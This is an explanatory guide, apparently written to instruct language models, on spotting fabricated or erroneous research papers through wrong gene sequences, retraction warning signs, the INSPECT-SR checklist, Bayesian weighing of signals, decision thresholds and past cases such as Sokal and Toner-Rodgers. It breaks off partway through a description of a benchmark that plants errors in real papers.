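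Park, West and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, screened more than 11,700 papers with it. They checked the sequences in 3,423 flagged papers by hand and found at least one wrong sequence in 712. These are the genetics papers that GIJN reported were mostly still uncorrected. In the journal *Oncology Reports*, the problem affected between 8.3% and 12.6% of original articles each year from 2014 to 2018. More prestigious journals also publish wrong sequences. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* found that 3.8% of the 6,647 sequences checked in *Molecular Cancer* were wrong.

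Many of these errors are probably honest. An author may use the right sequence in the laboratory and copy the wrong one into the paper. Park and colleagues say that some of the 712 papers almost certainly report genuine research. They are more suspicious when the printed sequences could not have produced the results. Most of the wrong sequences were primers, short pieces of DNA that work in pairs to copy the stretch of a gene between them. If one primer matches the intended gene and the other matches a different gene, the reaction should fail. Such pairs appeared in 237 papers. Most pairs with a wrong primer should have failed, yet the papers reported the results expected from correct pairs.

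The same wrong sequence in several papers is further evidence of a shared source. In 31 of the 75 problematic papers about single genes, the supposedly inactive control RNA was the same sequence or a close variant, and that sequence matches the gene *TPD52L2*. Independent authors are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, just as they are unlikely to produce graphs with identical noise. The shared source could be a supplier that sold many laboratories a mislabelled product, so a model should check where the authors obtained the RNA.

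### Five patterns in retracted papers

Some reviewers look for broader signs in the way a paper argues. Khuder (2025), in *Opening Pandora's box*, asked what doctoral students would notice in retracted papers. In Khuder's writing course at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, 55 science and engineering students took a module on critical reading. They practised together on Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, and then each could choose a retracted or a non-retracted paper to analyse. Twenty chose a retracted one.

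These students answered guided questions about their papers and wrote reflections of about 300 words. Khuder grouped their observations into themes, and a second researcher independently coded a quarter of the reflections. Five patterns emerged:

| Pattern | Example from the students | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Intertextual falsification (misused or invented references) | A paper cited a UN climate report for the opposite of its findings | The cited source |
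| Methodological opacity (missing details) | The authors compared an experiment with simulations but barely explained the simulations | Some idea of what such papers normally report |
| Rhetorical overstatement | "Excellent results", very clean graphs and no room for doubt | Similar papers to compare |
| Rhetorical inconsistency | The authors claimed to randomise participants but gave whole groups the same treatment | Only the paper |
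| Terminological distortion (misused or empty jargon) | A list of machine learning terms with no explanation | Sometimes only the paper, sometimes the field's vocabulary |

Khuder did not compare the retracted papers with genuine ones and left out the students who had not chosen a retracted paper, so the study gives no false alarm rate for any pattern. All twenty students found misused or invented references, but they knew they were reading retracted papers, and the exercise had taught them to look for weaknesses. They might have found vague methods and confident claims in many sound papers too. Many chose famous cases, which may not resemble ordinary fabrications.

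Khuder designed the study to train reviewers, not to measure how common the patterns are. He describes such patterns as warning signs that don't prove misconduct. The university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Five early warning signs of research misconduct*, makes the stronger claim that the patterns "characterise unreliable research".

Studies with comparison groups support some of the patterns better than others. Khuder cites Markowitz and Hancock, who compared 253 papers retracted for data fraud with matched unretracted papers. The fraudulent papers had more jargon, more abstract language and more references, and were harder to read. But Dehdarirad and Schirone studied biochemistry papers and found less language expressing certainty in retracted papers than in others, which seems to conflict with the pattern of overstatement. Khuder thinks authors can also convey certainty by leaving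 out doubts, which a word count would miss. That may be true, but until someone tests it on genuine papers, a model should give a confident tone very little weight.

### What fluent AI writing changes

Wording has become a weaker sign of fabrication because fabricators no longer need to write badly. Wise told Singh Chawla in 2023 that paraphrasing software had already improved enough to produce few tortured phrases, and that ChatGPT would end them because people could generate new text instead of disguising old text. The Screener flags more papers from 2020 to 2022 than from any other period, which fits his prediction. The Screener still helps clean up older literature, and it also searches for text that authors accidentally copied from a chatbot's reply.

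Detecting AI writing is not a good replacement for checking the text itself. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) studied abstracts from the journal PNAS and rewrites of them by 23 language model versions. A commercial detector mistook rewrites for human writing more often in some disciplines than in others. The study also cites evidence that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often than writing by native speakers.

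Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not detect fabrication, because honest authors also use AI to improve their English. Suppose 60% of fabricated papers and 40% of genuine ones had been polished with language models. Detecting AI writing would then multiply the odds of fabrication by only 1.5, for example from 1:16 to about 1:11. If honest authors used these tools as often as fabricators, detecting AI writing would provide no evidence of fabrication.

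Polishing sentences does not by itself fix a contradiction. The software can improve every sentence in the kidney passage and still leave in the claim that a two-year follow-up ended after 16 months for the last patient. It can also leave a wrong gene sequence unchanged.

However, fabricators can ask a language model to look for contradictions before they submit a paper. A capable model will probably find the obvious ones, so this signal may weaken as well, though more slowly. A model can also introduce contradictions when it edits an honest author's paper, for instance by shortening "up to 24 months" to "24 months". An earlier draft or the trial protocol would help identify such mistakes.

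## Combining the signals into a judgement

A model that checks a long paper closely will usually find something wrong and must then decide how much it matters. Systematic reviewers face the same decision about every trial they might include, and Wilkinson and colleagues built INSPECT-SR to guide them. It has 21 checks for randomised trials, with instructions for turning the answers into one of three grades. It covers any area of healthcare and doesn't require patient records, so a model could use it on the kidney trial.

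### How INSPECT-SR works

Wilkinson and colleagues began with 76 candidate checks, drawn from earlier research and a survey of experts. They tested these on trials from 50 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, and cut the list to 69. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants score each item, see the others' scores and score it again. In the first round, 148 people rated each check from 1 to 9 for usefulness and feasibility, and 134 did so in the second. At least 80% of the second group rated 29 of the checks 7 or higher for usefulness, and these went forward. Experts then debated them in online meetings and kept 21.

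The list reflects what experts believe will expose untrustworthy trials. The survey did not measure how often each problem occurs in fabricated and genuine trials, so the checks have no likelihood ratios.

| Domain | Checks | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Post-publication notices | 3 | Retractions and expressions of concern, for this trial or the team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Doubtful ethics approval, late or missing registration, implausible recruitment, methods that the team's resources could not support |
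| Text and figures | 2 | Copied text or tables, text that doesn't fit the study, manipulated or duplicated images |
| Results | 11 | Impossible means, wrong statistics, implausible baseline data or dropout, contradictory numbers |

A "yes" to any check indicates a potential problem. The reviewer grades each domain as having no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. The overall grade should normally be at least as severe as the worst domain grade, and "some concerns" in several domains can justify "serious concerns" overall. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend excluding trials with serious concerns from a review. The reviewer can calculate the results with and without trials that have some concerns.

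Quick and decisive checks come first. A retraction is usually enough for a judgement of serious concerns, and the reviewer can stop there. *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a similar tool, checking for a retraction took just over a minute per trial, while judging whether the results were plausible took seven to nine minutes. A model can do both quickly, but checking for a retraction first still spares the pharmacist a long list of small inconsistencies in a paper the journal has already retracted.

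### Why there is no scoring formula

Wilkinson and colleagues want reviewers to use the checks to reach a judgement and explain it, but they do not say how many "yes" answers make a concern serious. Leaving out a threshold makes sense because the same answer can describe very different problems. For example, a check can produce a "yes" for one misprinted mean or for a whole table of impossible means.

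The checks also overlap. If the kidney paper misprints the size of one group, the reviewer might answer "yes" to the checks on participant numbers, mismatches between text and tables, and other contradictions. A scoring formula could then count one typing mistake three times.

Some reviewers use a score. Tan, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction*, examined 18 trials of two drugs for starting labour. They scored ten of them with a checklist called TRACT, on which a higher score means more concerns, and accepted those that scored 8 or less. They call this cut-off "arbitrary". A journal later retracted a trial that had scored 10, which they took as evidence that the cut-off was justified. But a cut-off of 9 would have rejected that trial too, and one retraction can't show how many sound trials either cut-off would reject.

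Even when grades replace the score, someone still has to decide which grades to accept. Flanagan, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Misoprostol Versus Oxytocin for the Prevention of Postpartum Haemorrhage*, used TRACT to grade 69 trials of drugs that prevent heavy bleeding after childbirth. They rated 23 as low risk, 39 as moderate and 7 as high, and accepted only the low-risk trials. If they had rejected only the high-risk ones, 62 trials would have remained instead of 23.

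INSPECT-SR also gives no verdict on fraud, because honest error usually remains possible. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* explains that reviewers don't have to assume misconduct or prove deliberate wrongdoing, so they can set aside a trial with impossible results straight away.

### What the user test did not measure

Forty people tested a draft of INSPECT-SR and answered a survey about it. They typically assessed three trials each, taking a median of 45 minutes per trial. Thirty-seven thought their judgements were reasonable, and 28 said they would choose to use the tool in future. Wilkinson and colleagues had invited 148 people, so those who answered may have been unusually keen.

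The test did not measure whether the judgements were correct, or whether two people would grade the same trial alike. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against testing accuracy by comparing the grades with retractions, because journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. The tool still needs testing, and trials whose patient records someone has examined would probably be a better standard.

Weibel and colleagues measured agreement between two reviewers using their own tool, RIA. A beginner and a more experienced reviewer independently rated 206 COVID-19 trials as "no concern", "awaiting classification" or "exclude". Agreement is usually expressed as kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.50 overall, but it was 0.75 for retractions, which anyone can look up, and only 0.12 for the plausibility of the results.

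Beginners had unresolved doubts about the results of 65 of the 113 trials they assessed at that step, compared with 18 of 126 for the experienced reviewers. Their experience was in reviewing evidence, so practice with the checks may reduce unfounded suspicion even in someone who doesn't know the disease. Weibel and colleagues did not test this. Agreement on INSPECT-SR could be better or worse.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people assess each trial independently and then confer. They don't require either person to know advanced statistics, but think it would probably help if one of them knew the subject. Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for a second reviewer, since both runs are likely to miss the same things.

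### Updating on several signals

The same reasoning can be written as a calculation, although the likelihood ratios are mostly guesses. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 5% of the papers a model receives are fabricated. One paper contains an invented reference, which is four times as common in fabricated papers as in genuine ones. It also reports a result that its methods could not have produced, which is six times as common in fabricated papers.

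1. A base rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.
2. The invented reference multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 19. The probability of fabrication is now 4/23, or about 17%.
3. The unexplained result multiplies them by 6, to 24 to 19. The probability is now 24/43, or about 56%.

The last step is correct only if the signals are independent among genuine papers and among fabricated ones, which may not be true. For example, if an honest author carelessly lets a chatbot draft the paper, the chatbot might both invent a reference and leave out the sentence that describes a questionnaire. Finding the second problem after the first then adds less evidence of fabrication than it would if the signals were independent.

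Counts for 10,000 papers show the difference:

| Signals in the paper | Of 500 fabricated papers | Of 9,500 genuine papers | Chance of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | 200 | 950 | 17% |
| Unexplained result | 150 | 475 | 24% |
| Both, if independent | 60 | about 48 | 56% |
| Both, if careless drafting often causes them together | 120 | 285 | 30% |

In the last row, 24% of fabricated papers and 3% of genuine ones have both signals, so together they have a likelihood ratio of 8 instead of 24. The second signal now only doubles the odds. In general, its ratio has to come from papers that already show the first signal:

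P(second signal | first signal, fabricated) / P(second signal | first signal, genuine)

Here that is 120/200 divided by 285/950, or 60% divided by 30%.

Dependence can also make a pair of signals stronger. If the two signals often occurred together in fabricated papers but were unrelated in genuine ones, 120 fabricated papers and about 48 genuine ones would show both, and the probability of fabrication would be 72%. A model seldom has the data to tell which case applies. A cautious approach is to group the signals that one innocent cause could explain and count only the strongest in each group. In this example, the model would use only the ratio of 6 and arrive at 24%.

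### When nothing counts in the author's favour

Klaassen (2014), in *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies*, applied this kind of calculation to a real complaint about a psychology paper by Förster and Denzler, since retracted. The paper reported 12 similar experiments. Each compared three groups, and the middle group's mean was always close to halfway between the other two. In one experiment the means were 2.87, 3.83 and 4.79, so the middle one was exactly halfway. With 20 people per group and the reported standard deviations, chance alone would typically have moved it about 0.3 from the midpoint, even if the true means were evenly spaced.

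For each experiment, Klaassen calculated a likelihood ratio, which measured how much more likely the data were if the groups were linked, as they might be if someone had adjusted the numbers, than if they were independent. All 12 ratios were above 2, compared with 3 of 21 in similar studies by other authors. Genuine data should produce a ratio of at least 2 about a quarter of the time, so the chance of it happening in all 12 experiments is about 6 in 100 million.

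Klaassen also recommended multiplying the ratios to judge a whole paper, but this step is flawed. For each experiment, he used whichever strength of link fitted the data best, even if that was almost no link. The ratio can therefore never fall below 1, so no result can count in the author's favour. He defended this by arguing that very good science can't compensate for bad science.

Matuschek (2015), in *Fraud detection with statistics*, objected that the product grows with every experiment, even when all the data are honest. About one honest experiment in four at least doubles it, so we would expect about three of these in an honest paper with 12 experiments, enough to multiply the odds of fabrication by at least 8. Klaassen's approach also led to a cut-off of 6 for a single experiment, which honest data would exceed about 8% of the time. Matuschek considered this a high risk of falsely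 accusing a colleague.

Matuschek's alternative tests all the experiments in a paper together, so group means far from the midpoint can offset group means close to it. The results of the paper in the complaint still looked extremely unlikely, with a p-value of about 7 in a billion. But another of Förster's papers, which a report for the University of Amsterdam had classed as showing strong evidence of unreliable data, had a p-value of 0.25. Matuschek also points out that even a very small p-value shows only that the groups are linked, not that someone manipulated them.

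A model can make Klaassen's mistake without doing any arithmetic, by listing every failed check and leaving out the ones that passed.

### What a clean result is worth

Passing a check should lower the odds of fabrication, but often only slightly. In Carlisle's study of submitted trials, 61 of the 73 trials with false data passed his baseline test, as did 440 of the other 453. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore 84% divided by 97%, or 0.86. If 5% of trials were fabricated, a trial that passed would still have a 4.3% chance of being fabricated.

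Each further check a paper passes may add little evidence that it is genuine, because one cause can explain all the passes. Tables calculated from simulated patient records will pass every arithmetic check, as will those from an honest trial with a careful statistician.

The worked example for *bayesma*, an R package that automates part of INSPECT-SR, shows how a calculation can give too much weight to passing checks. Its simulated trials start with a 90% chance of being trustworthy, and four that pass the checks end at 99.5% or higher. That increase would be justified only if trustworthy trials were at least 20 times as likely to pass as untrustworthy ones. For Carlisle's baseline test, they were only 1.16 times as likely. The package also runs several other checks, but the example doesn't show that they make up the difference.

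Fabricators can also use the checks themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues expect INSPECT-SR to expose and deter many more fake trials than it helps to create, since most fabricators have probably assumed that nobody would look. They are unsure whether people will manage to evade it, by hand or with language models. If they do, a pass will be less reassuring. A failure will also be weaker evidence of fabrication, because a larger share of failures will come from honest mistakes.

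Patient records are harder to fake convincingly. Tan and colleagues obtained them for eight trials and rejected three. In one spreadsheet, more than half of the patients had duplicated data. In another, the body mass index column contained a random number generator. In the third, the mothers' ages had an unlikely distribution and the data did not reproduce the published delivery times. Flanagan and colleagues rejected four of the ten datasets they received, for reasons that included missing data and doubts about randomisation. The trial investigators had all agreed to share their data, so willingness to share does not prove that the data are sound.

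### How sure to be before acting

The probability at which a model should recommend an action depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let F be the cost of acting when the paper is sound, and M the cost of failing to act when it is not. If p is the probability that the paper is unsound, acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

For the pharmacist, acting means leaving the dosing note unchanged. Suppose adopting a wrong dose would do nine times as much harm as delaying a good one. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and a paper with a 30% chance of being unsound is well above it. Looking up the trial's registration takes almost no effort, so even a slight doubt justifies it. An accusation of fraud could ruin an honest author's career. If a false accusation were 19 times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold for making one would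 be 95%.

Honest errors also make the dosing note unsafe, so the pharmacist's probability that the note is unsafe is higher than the probability of fabrication. The threshold is also lower.

Klaassen notes that courts favour the accused when in doubt, but he thinks that in science doubt should count against the paper. He suggests withdrawing a paper once fabrication is at least as likely as not. That threshold is far too high for deciding whether to rely on a dose the paper reports, and too low for making a public accusation.

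Excluding trials too readily can also weaken a meta-analysis. When Weibel and colleagues kept only the trials that raised no concern, the typical meta-analysis lost 60% of its trials. The results often became less precise but rarely changed direction. Of the 59 trials they excluded outright, 51 were registered late or not at all. The researchers stress that this does not show the results are false.

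In Tan and colleagues' review, the exclusions changed the conclusion. Across all 18 trials, the odds of a vaginal delivery appeared 19% higher with oral misoprostol than with the other drug. Across the 12 trials they trusted, the odds were only 8% higher, and the data were compatible with no difference.

Even specialists disagree about thresholds. Cochrane considered when to retract a review for including retracted trials. Some people thought 15% of the data coming from a retracted study was enough, others wanted more than half, and others would rarely retract a review for this reason alone. Cochrane set no number and decides case by case.

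### What to tell the user

A model should start with what its findings mean for the user's decision, then list what it checked, what failed, which innocent explanations fit and what would settle the matter. An exact probability would rest on guessed likelihood ratios, so it would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

Innocent explanations are worth checking carefully. Weibel and colleagues sent authors 165 queries about their trials and received 35 replies, which led them to clear 28 trials. Authors with good answers may have been more willing to reply, but many of the doubts had harmless causes. Since most queries went unanswered, silence is also weak evidence of guilt.

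Suppose the kidney paper reports 104 patients on the drug, 98 on placebo and 212 in total, with nobody missing, and says that 12.3% of those on the drug died. A good reply to the pharmacist could read:

> I'd leave the dosing note as it is for now, because the patient numbers in this paper don't add up and the problem affects the death rate you would be relying on. I checked the totals, percentages and p-values with code, looked up all 31 references, compared the paper with its registry entry, and searched for retractions and expressions of concern. Two checks failed. The two groups add up to 202 patients, but the paper reports 212 patients and no dropouts. It also reports that 12.3% of the 104 patients on the drug died, which is impossible because 12 deaths would be 11.5% and 13 would be 12.5%. One typing mistake could explain both errors. If the drug group had 114 patients, the total would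 be 212, 14 deaths would be 12.3%, and the drug's apparent benefit would be unchanged. I can't tell from the paper whether that is what happened, so I've drafted an email below asking the authors to confirm how many patients were in each group and how many died. Their answer would explain the numbers, but it wouldn't verify the trial, because I haven't seen the patient records. I also don't know whether such a large benefit is plausible in this disease, so I'd suggest asking a kidney specialist before you change the dose.

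## What outsiders have caught and what they have missed

The reply to the pharmacist leaves one question to a kidney specialist: whether such a large benefit is plausible. Anyone who consults specialists then has to decide which to believe. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject that he would trust and no time to become an expert.

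### What a novice can judge

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use. He was not writing about invented research, but a fabricator can imitate most of them:

| Evidence | How a fabricator can imitate it | What is harder to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Fluent text with an answer to every objection | Details that an outsider can check |
| Agreement from other experts | Praise from people who never saw the data | An independent replication |
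| Credentials and ratings | Often no need, because the fabricator has a real degree and a real post | A specialist's opinion of this particular paper |
| Interests and biases | Leaving out a conflict of interest | Funding records held by someone else |
| Track record | A list of earlier papers, which may also be invented | Earlier results that others have confirmed |

The arguments are hard to use because a novice can't tell whether many of their statements are true. Goldman calls such statements esoteric, and those a novice can verify exoteric. In the kidney paper, the claim about the drug's effect on kidney cells is esoteric, but a novice can check the sum of 104 and 98. GRIM, the reference checks and the search for contradictions all rely on exoteric statements in an otherwise esoteric paper.

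Goldman also allows some indirect evidence. If one expert rebuts every argument the other makes and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice in debating. A single paper provides even less evidence of this kind, since no opponent is there to object.

Agreement between experts adds evidence only if their judgments are at least partly independent. Suppose the first expert endorses 80% of true papers and 40% of false ones, so her endorsement doubles the odds that a paper is true. If a journalist then repeats 60% of her endorsements, whether the paper is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 60/60, or 1, and the article adds no evidence. A second expert who reanalyses the data might endorse 90% of the true papers that the first one accepted but only 10% of the false ones, which would multiply the odds by another 9.

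Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. His example is a prediction that a solar eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an astronomer can judge it now, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. Researchers have a similar record if other laboratories have confirmed their earlier findings. Honest newcomers have no such record, so its absence is weak evidence against a researcher.

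Other philosophers have since objected that it takes expertise to apply these criteria well. The novice has to know which credentials matter in the field, and whether two specialists reached their opinions separately. This is a serious objection to judging people, but it has less force against checking exoteric statements, because a novice can add up two groups of patients without judging anyone.

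### Errors planted in manuscripts

Several experiments have measured how many flaws reviewers find in a paper when the experimenters already know where the flaws are. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

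*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether training improves reviewers' work. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 reviewers for the medical journal *The BMJ* agreed to take part. After the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a control group received no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

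| Major errors found, out of 9 | First paper | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | about 2.6 | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| One-day workshop | about 2.6 | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Home study | about 2.6 | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error in the second paper than untrained reviewers did. By the third paper, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment, partly because the untrained reviewers had improved too.

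These results matter for outsiders because Schroter and colleagues chose trials about medical records and communication, which apply to every area of medicine. The reviewers needed to know how a trial works but not much about any disease. Even so, they missed about two-thirds of the major errors. A second report on the same experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), found that reviewers noticed biased randomisation most often. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

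The counts probably understate what reviewers can see. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a participant in one of the journal's eight-error tests recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look more closely. A reviewer like this scores three out of eight but gives the right advice. The planted errors were also mostly weaknesses of method, and reviewers may be better or worse at noticing invented data.

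Another limitation matters more for training a model: all three papers deserved rejection, so the trial measured how often reviewers rejected flawed papers but not how often they would reject sound ones. For the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained reviewers. The training may have taught reviewers to find errors, made them harsher on everything, or both, and a test that included sound papers would have helped distinguish these effects.

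Later research has added little about error detection. A 2023 Cochrane review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, found only one trial that measured it, apparently this one, and reported low confidence in the result. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, studied a much longer course. Over about 18 weeks, doctoral students attended 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops, where they reviewed real submissions with a mentor. Editors who didn't know which reports were written before the course and which after rated the later ones an average of 0.36 points higher on a five-point scale. The study had no control group. The editors also scored overall quality instead of counting errors, so the students may have learned to write better reports without finding more flaws.

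People also miss contradictions that take no special knowledge to spot. According to an editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies, finding about two each. Evidently, being able to check a statement doesn't help a reader who never thinks to check it. A day's training may not change that habit in a person, but a model can run the same list of checks on every table.

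### Sokal and the Bogdanov brothers

In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published an article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. The article argued that quantum gravity, the attempt to unite quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, supported several ideas then popular in cultural theory. Sokal then announced that he had deliberately filled it with nonsense and false statements. The journal did not use outside reviewers at the time, and nobody exposed the hoax before he did.

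Sokal said that every work he cited was real and every quotation accurate, so checking the references would not have helped. His credentials were also real, but they showed only that he understood physics, not that he meant what he wrote. The editors later said they had found the article a little hokey and had asked him to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes. He refused, and they printed it anyway.

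Sokal wrote the article so that any physics student would recognise it as a spoof. An outsider could have questioned parts of it too. One passage suggests that π, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, is a product of history rather than a constant. Someone who remembered school geometry could at least have asked what that meant. The editors needed a physicist to judge the rest, and they could easily have shown the article to one.

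In October 2002, physicists began emailing each other to ask whether the work of Igor and Grichka Bogdanov was a hoax like Sokal's. The twin brothers, who had presented science programmes on French television, had earned doctorates and published several papers about the origin of the universe. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, raised the question in an online newsgroup. The brothers insisted they were serious. The journal *Classical and Quantum Gravity*, which had published one of the papers after peer review, announced that the paper did not meet its standards.

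The critics mainly argued that the papers made no sense, not that the brothers had invented data. Eli Hawkins, another mathematical physicist, examined a paper whose main result was that the very early universe should satisfy a certain condition if it was in thermal equilibrium. He pointed out that this condition is practically the definition of thermal equilibrium for a quantum system. The paper didn't identify the system, which would have been the hard part.

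An outsider could find such an empty result by replacing a term with its definition, but specialists rarely print definitions of basic terms. A sound paper on the same subject would look just as obscure to an outsider, so flagging everything hard to follow would wrongly flag most of theoretical physics. Even some physicists could not tell whether the Bogdanovs' papers were meaningless or only badly written. By contrast, anyone who laid one of Schön's graphs over the other could see the duplicated noise.

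### A paper that crossed two fields

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company. Some of the scientists supposedly got an AI tool for designing materials earlier than others, and those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two leading economists at MIT, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and it was soon cited in Congress.

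*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, 2025) traces the doubts to January 2025, when Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed the two professors. He thought the tool sounded too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep so many discoveries secret.

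The professors investigated and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee. In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", but it kept the details of its review confidential. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company tried to withdraw. But 3M and Corning both told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or given him data. The most likely explanation therefore seems to be that the study was invented, although MIT has not publicly said so.

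*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in materials science, lists many warning signs. Together with those that Dugan and Lahart report, they need quite different kinds of knowledge:

| Warning sign | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|
| One company employs over a thousand people to discover materials as different as metal alloys and biomaterials | Knowledge of the industry, or a search |
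| The AI tool is too capable for its date | Knowledge of machine learning |
| Nearly every result is clear and statistically significant | Experience of real trials in any field |
| One score measures how new a material is, whether it is a metal or a polymer | Materials science |
| A graph of that score resembles one for drugs in a paper he cites | The cited paper, plus some materials science to see why it matters |
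| The number of research teams changes from 421 to 221 between drafts | Both drafts |

Spotting the last sign takes only arithmetic. If both drafts described the same 1,018 scientists, the average team grew from 2.4 people to 4.6 in five months. The share of ideas that came from AI also fell, from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. An honest author might have changed the definition of a team or corrected an early analysis, but a supervisor with no knowledge of materials could have asked about the changes. Outsiders who read only the final version could not compare the drafts.

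The blog post quotes two results from the final paper as p < 0.000, which is impossible if taken literally, because a probability can't be below zero. This apparent error would have proved little, since honest authors often write this when their software rounds a very small p-value to .000.

Contacting the company would have been a simple and more useful check. According to Dugan and Lahart, a United Nations agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered corningresearch.com, which someone could have used to send convincing emails. A checker should therefore contact a company at the address on its official website, not one the author supplies. Since the paper did not name the company, someone at MIT would first have had to ask for the name in confidence.

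The economists who praised the paper were experts on its statistics and its account of the labour market, but outsiders on how laboratories measure new materials. Elkan had led machine-learning teams at Amazon and knew what the software could plausibly do, though he was neither an economist nor a materials scientist. Whether someone is an outsider therefore depends on the claim, and one paper can contain claims from several fields. A model could sort the claims by field and give the user a specific question for the right specialist, such as whether one score can compare a polymer with an alloy.

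### Which signals outsiders can use

Outsiders have done best with arithmetic, duplication and sources. Heathers, who is not a criminologist, tested criminology papers, and Cabanac and colleagues, who are computer scientists, found tortured phrases across many fields. Anyone can compare two gene sequences letter by letter or look up a reference. These outsiders succeeded by applying a particular test, often with software, whereas the 260 readers read a report without one.

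People have done badly at judging whether an unfamiliar method could work. The editors of *Social Text* could not assess the physics, and the economists apparently missed the problems with the materials. Fabrication is just as hard for outsiders to spot when the effect size is plausible. The blog post's writer saw the press coverage of Toner-Rodgers's paper when it appeared and found the results unsurprising, since AI tools might well make researchers more productive.

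Elkan's email is a partial exception, because some of his doubts relied on common sense about how companies behave. But the same reasoning can mislead, since a company might keep a discovery secret until it has filed the patents, or to stop competitors from buying the same tool. Doubts of this kind justify asking for records but are weak grounds for rejecting a paper.

| What needs checking | Can an outsider do it? | Main risk |
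|---|---|---|
| Totals, impossible means, contradictions | Yes, with a list of checks | Missing a legitimate exception |
| Copied graphs, text or data | Yes, if the other copy is available | Mistaking a shared control group for copying |
| References, companies and registrations | Yes, with a search tool or an email | Treating a missing record as proof |
| Whether the method could work | Seldom | Accepting impressive terms, or rejecting unfamiliar ones |
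| Whether the effect is plausible | Only against similar studies | Rejecting a real breakthrough |

### Fabrications that nobody noticed

Known cases are a poor sample of all fabrications because they include only the ones somebody noticed. Suppose there are 100 careless fabrications with impossible numbers and 100 careful ones without. If investigators catch 60 of the careless ones and 5 of the careful ones, 60 of the 65 known cases, or 92%, will contain impossible numbers. Anyone who studied only those cases would conclude that checking the arithmetic exposes nearly all fabrication, although in this example it exposes only 60 of 200, or 30%.

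The known cases also overrepresent papers that attracted attention. Toner-Rodgers's paper reached Elkan after newspapers had covered it, and according to the blog post, it would probably have passed peer review if it had been less prominent. The same invented study in a minor journal might never have reached a reader with the right mix of knowledge, and nobody knows how many undetected papers like that exist.

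Warning signs are also easier to see once you know the answer. The blog post appeared after MIT had disavowed the paper, and its writer admits the benefit of hindsight. A blinded comparison reduces this problem. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists looked for discrepancies in 50 retracted trial reports and 50 unretracted ones from the same journals, presented in random order with the retraction marks removed. Even so, the retracted group could only include trials that somebody had already caught, and some of the unretracted reports may be undetected fabrications.

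The stories also leave out false alarms. Elkan became part of the Toner-Rodgers story because his suspicion turned out to be justified. Other readers have presumably sent professors equally confident emails about papers that turned out to be sound, but nobody has counted them, so the share of such warnings that are right is unknown.

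## How well models detect fabrication in whole papers

Researchers test language models much as reviewers for *The BMJ* were tested, by planting errors in real papers and counting how many each model finds. They can also give models papers in which every result is invented. This is a different task because an invented paper may be consistent throughout, while a planted error contradicts the genuine paper around it.

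### Errors planted in real papers

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used two models, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to plant errors in papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. The procedure had five steps:

1. The model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages to introduce an error that undermines the claim.
3. A fresh copy of the model discards errors that are invalid or too easy.
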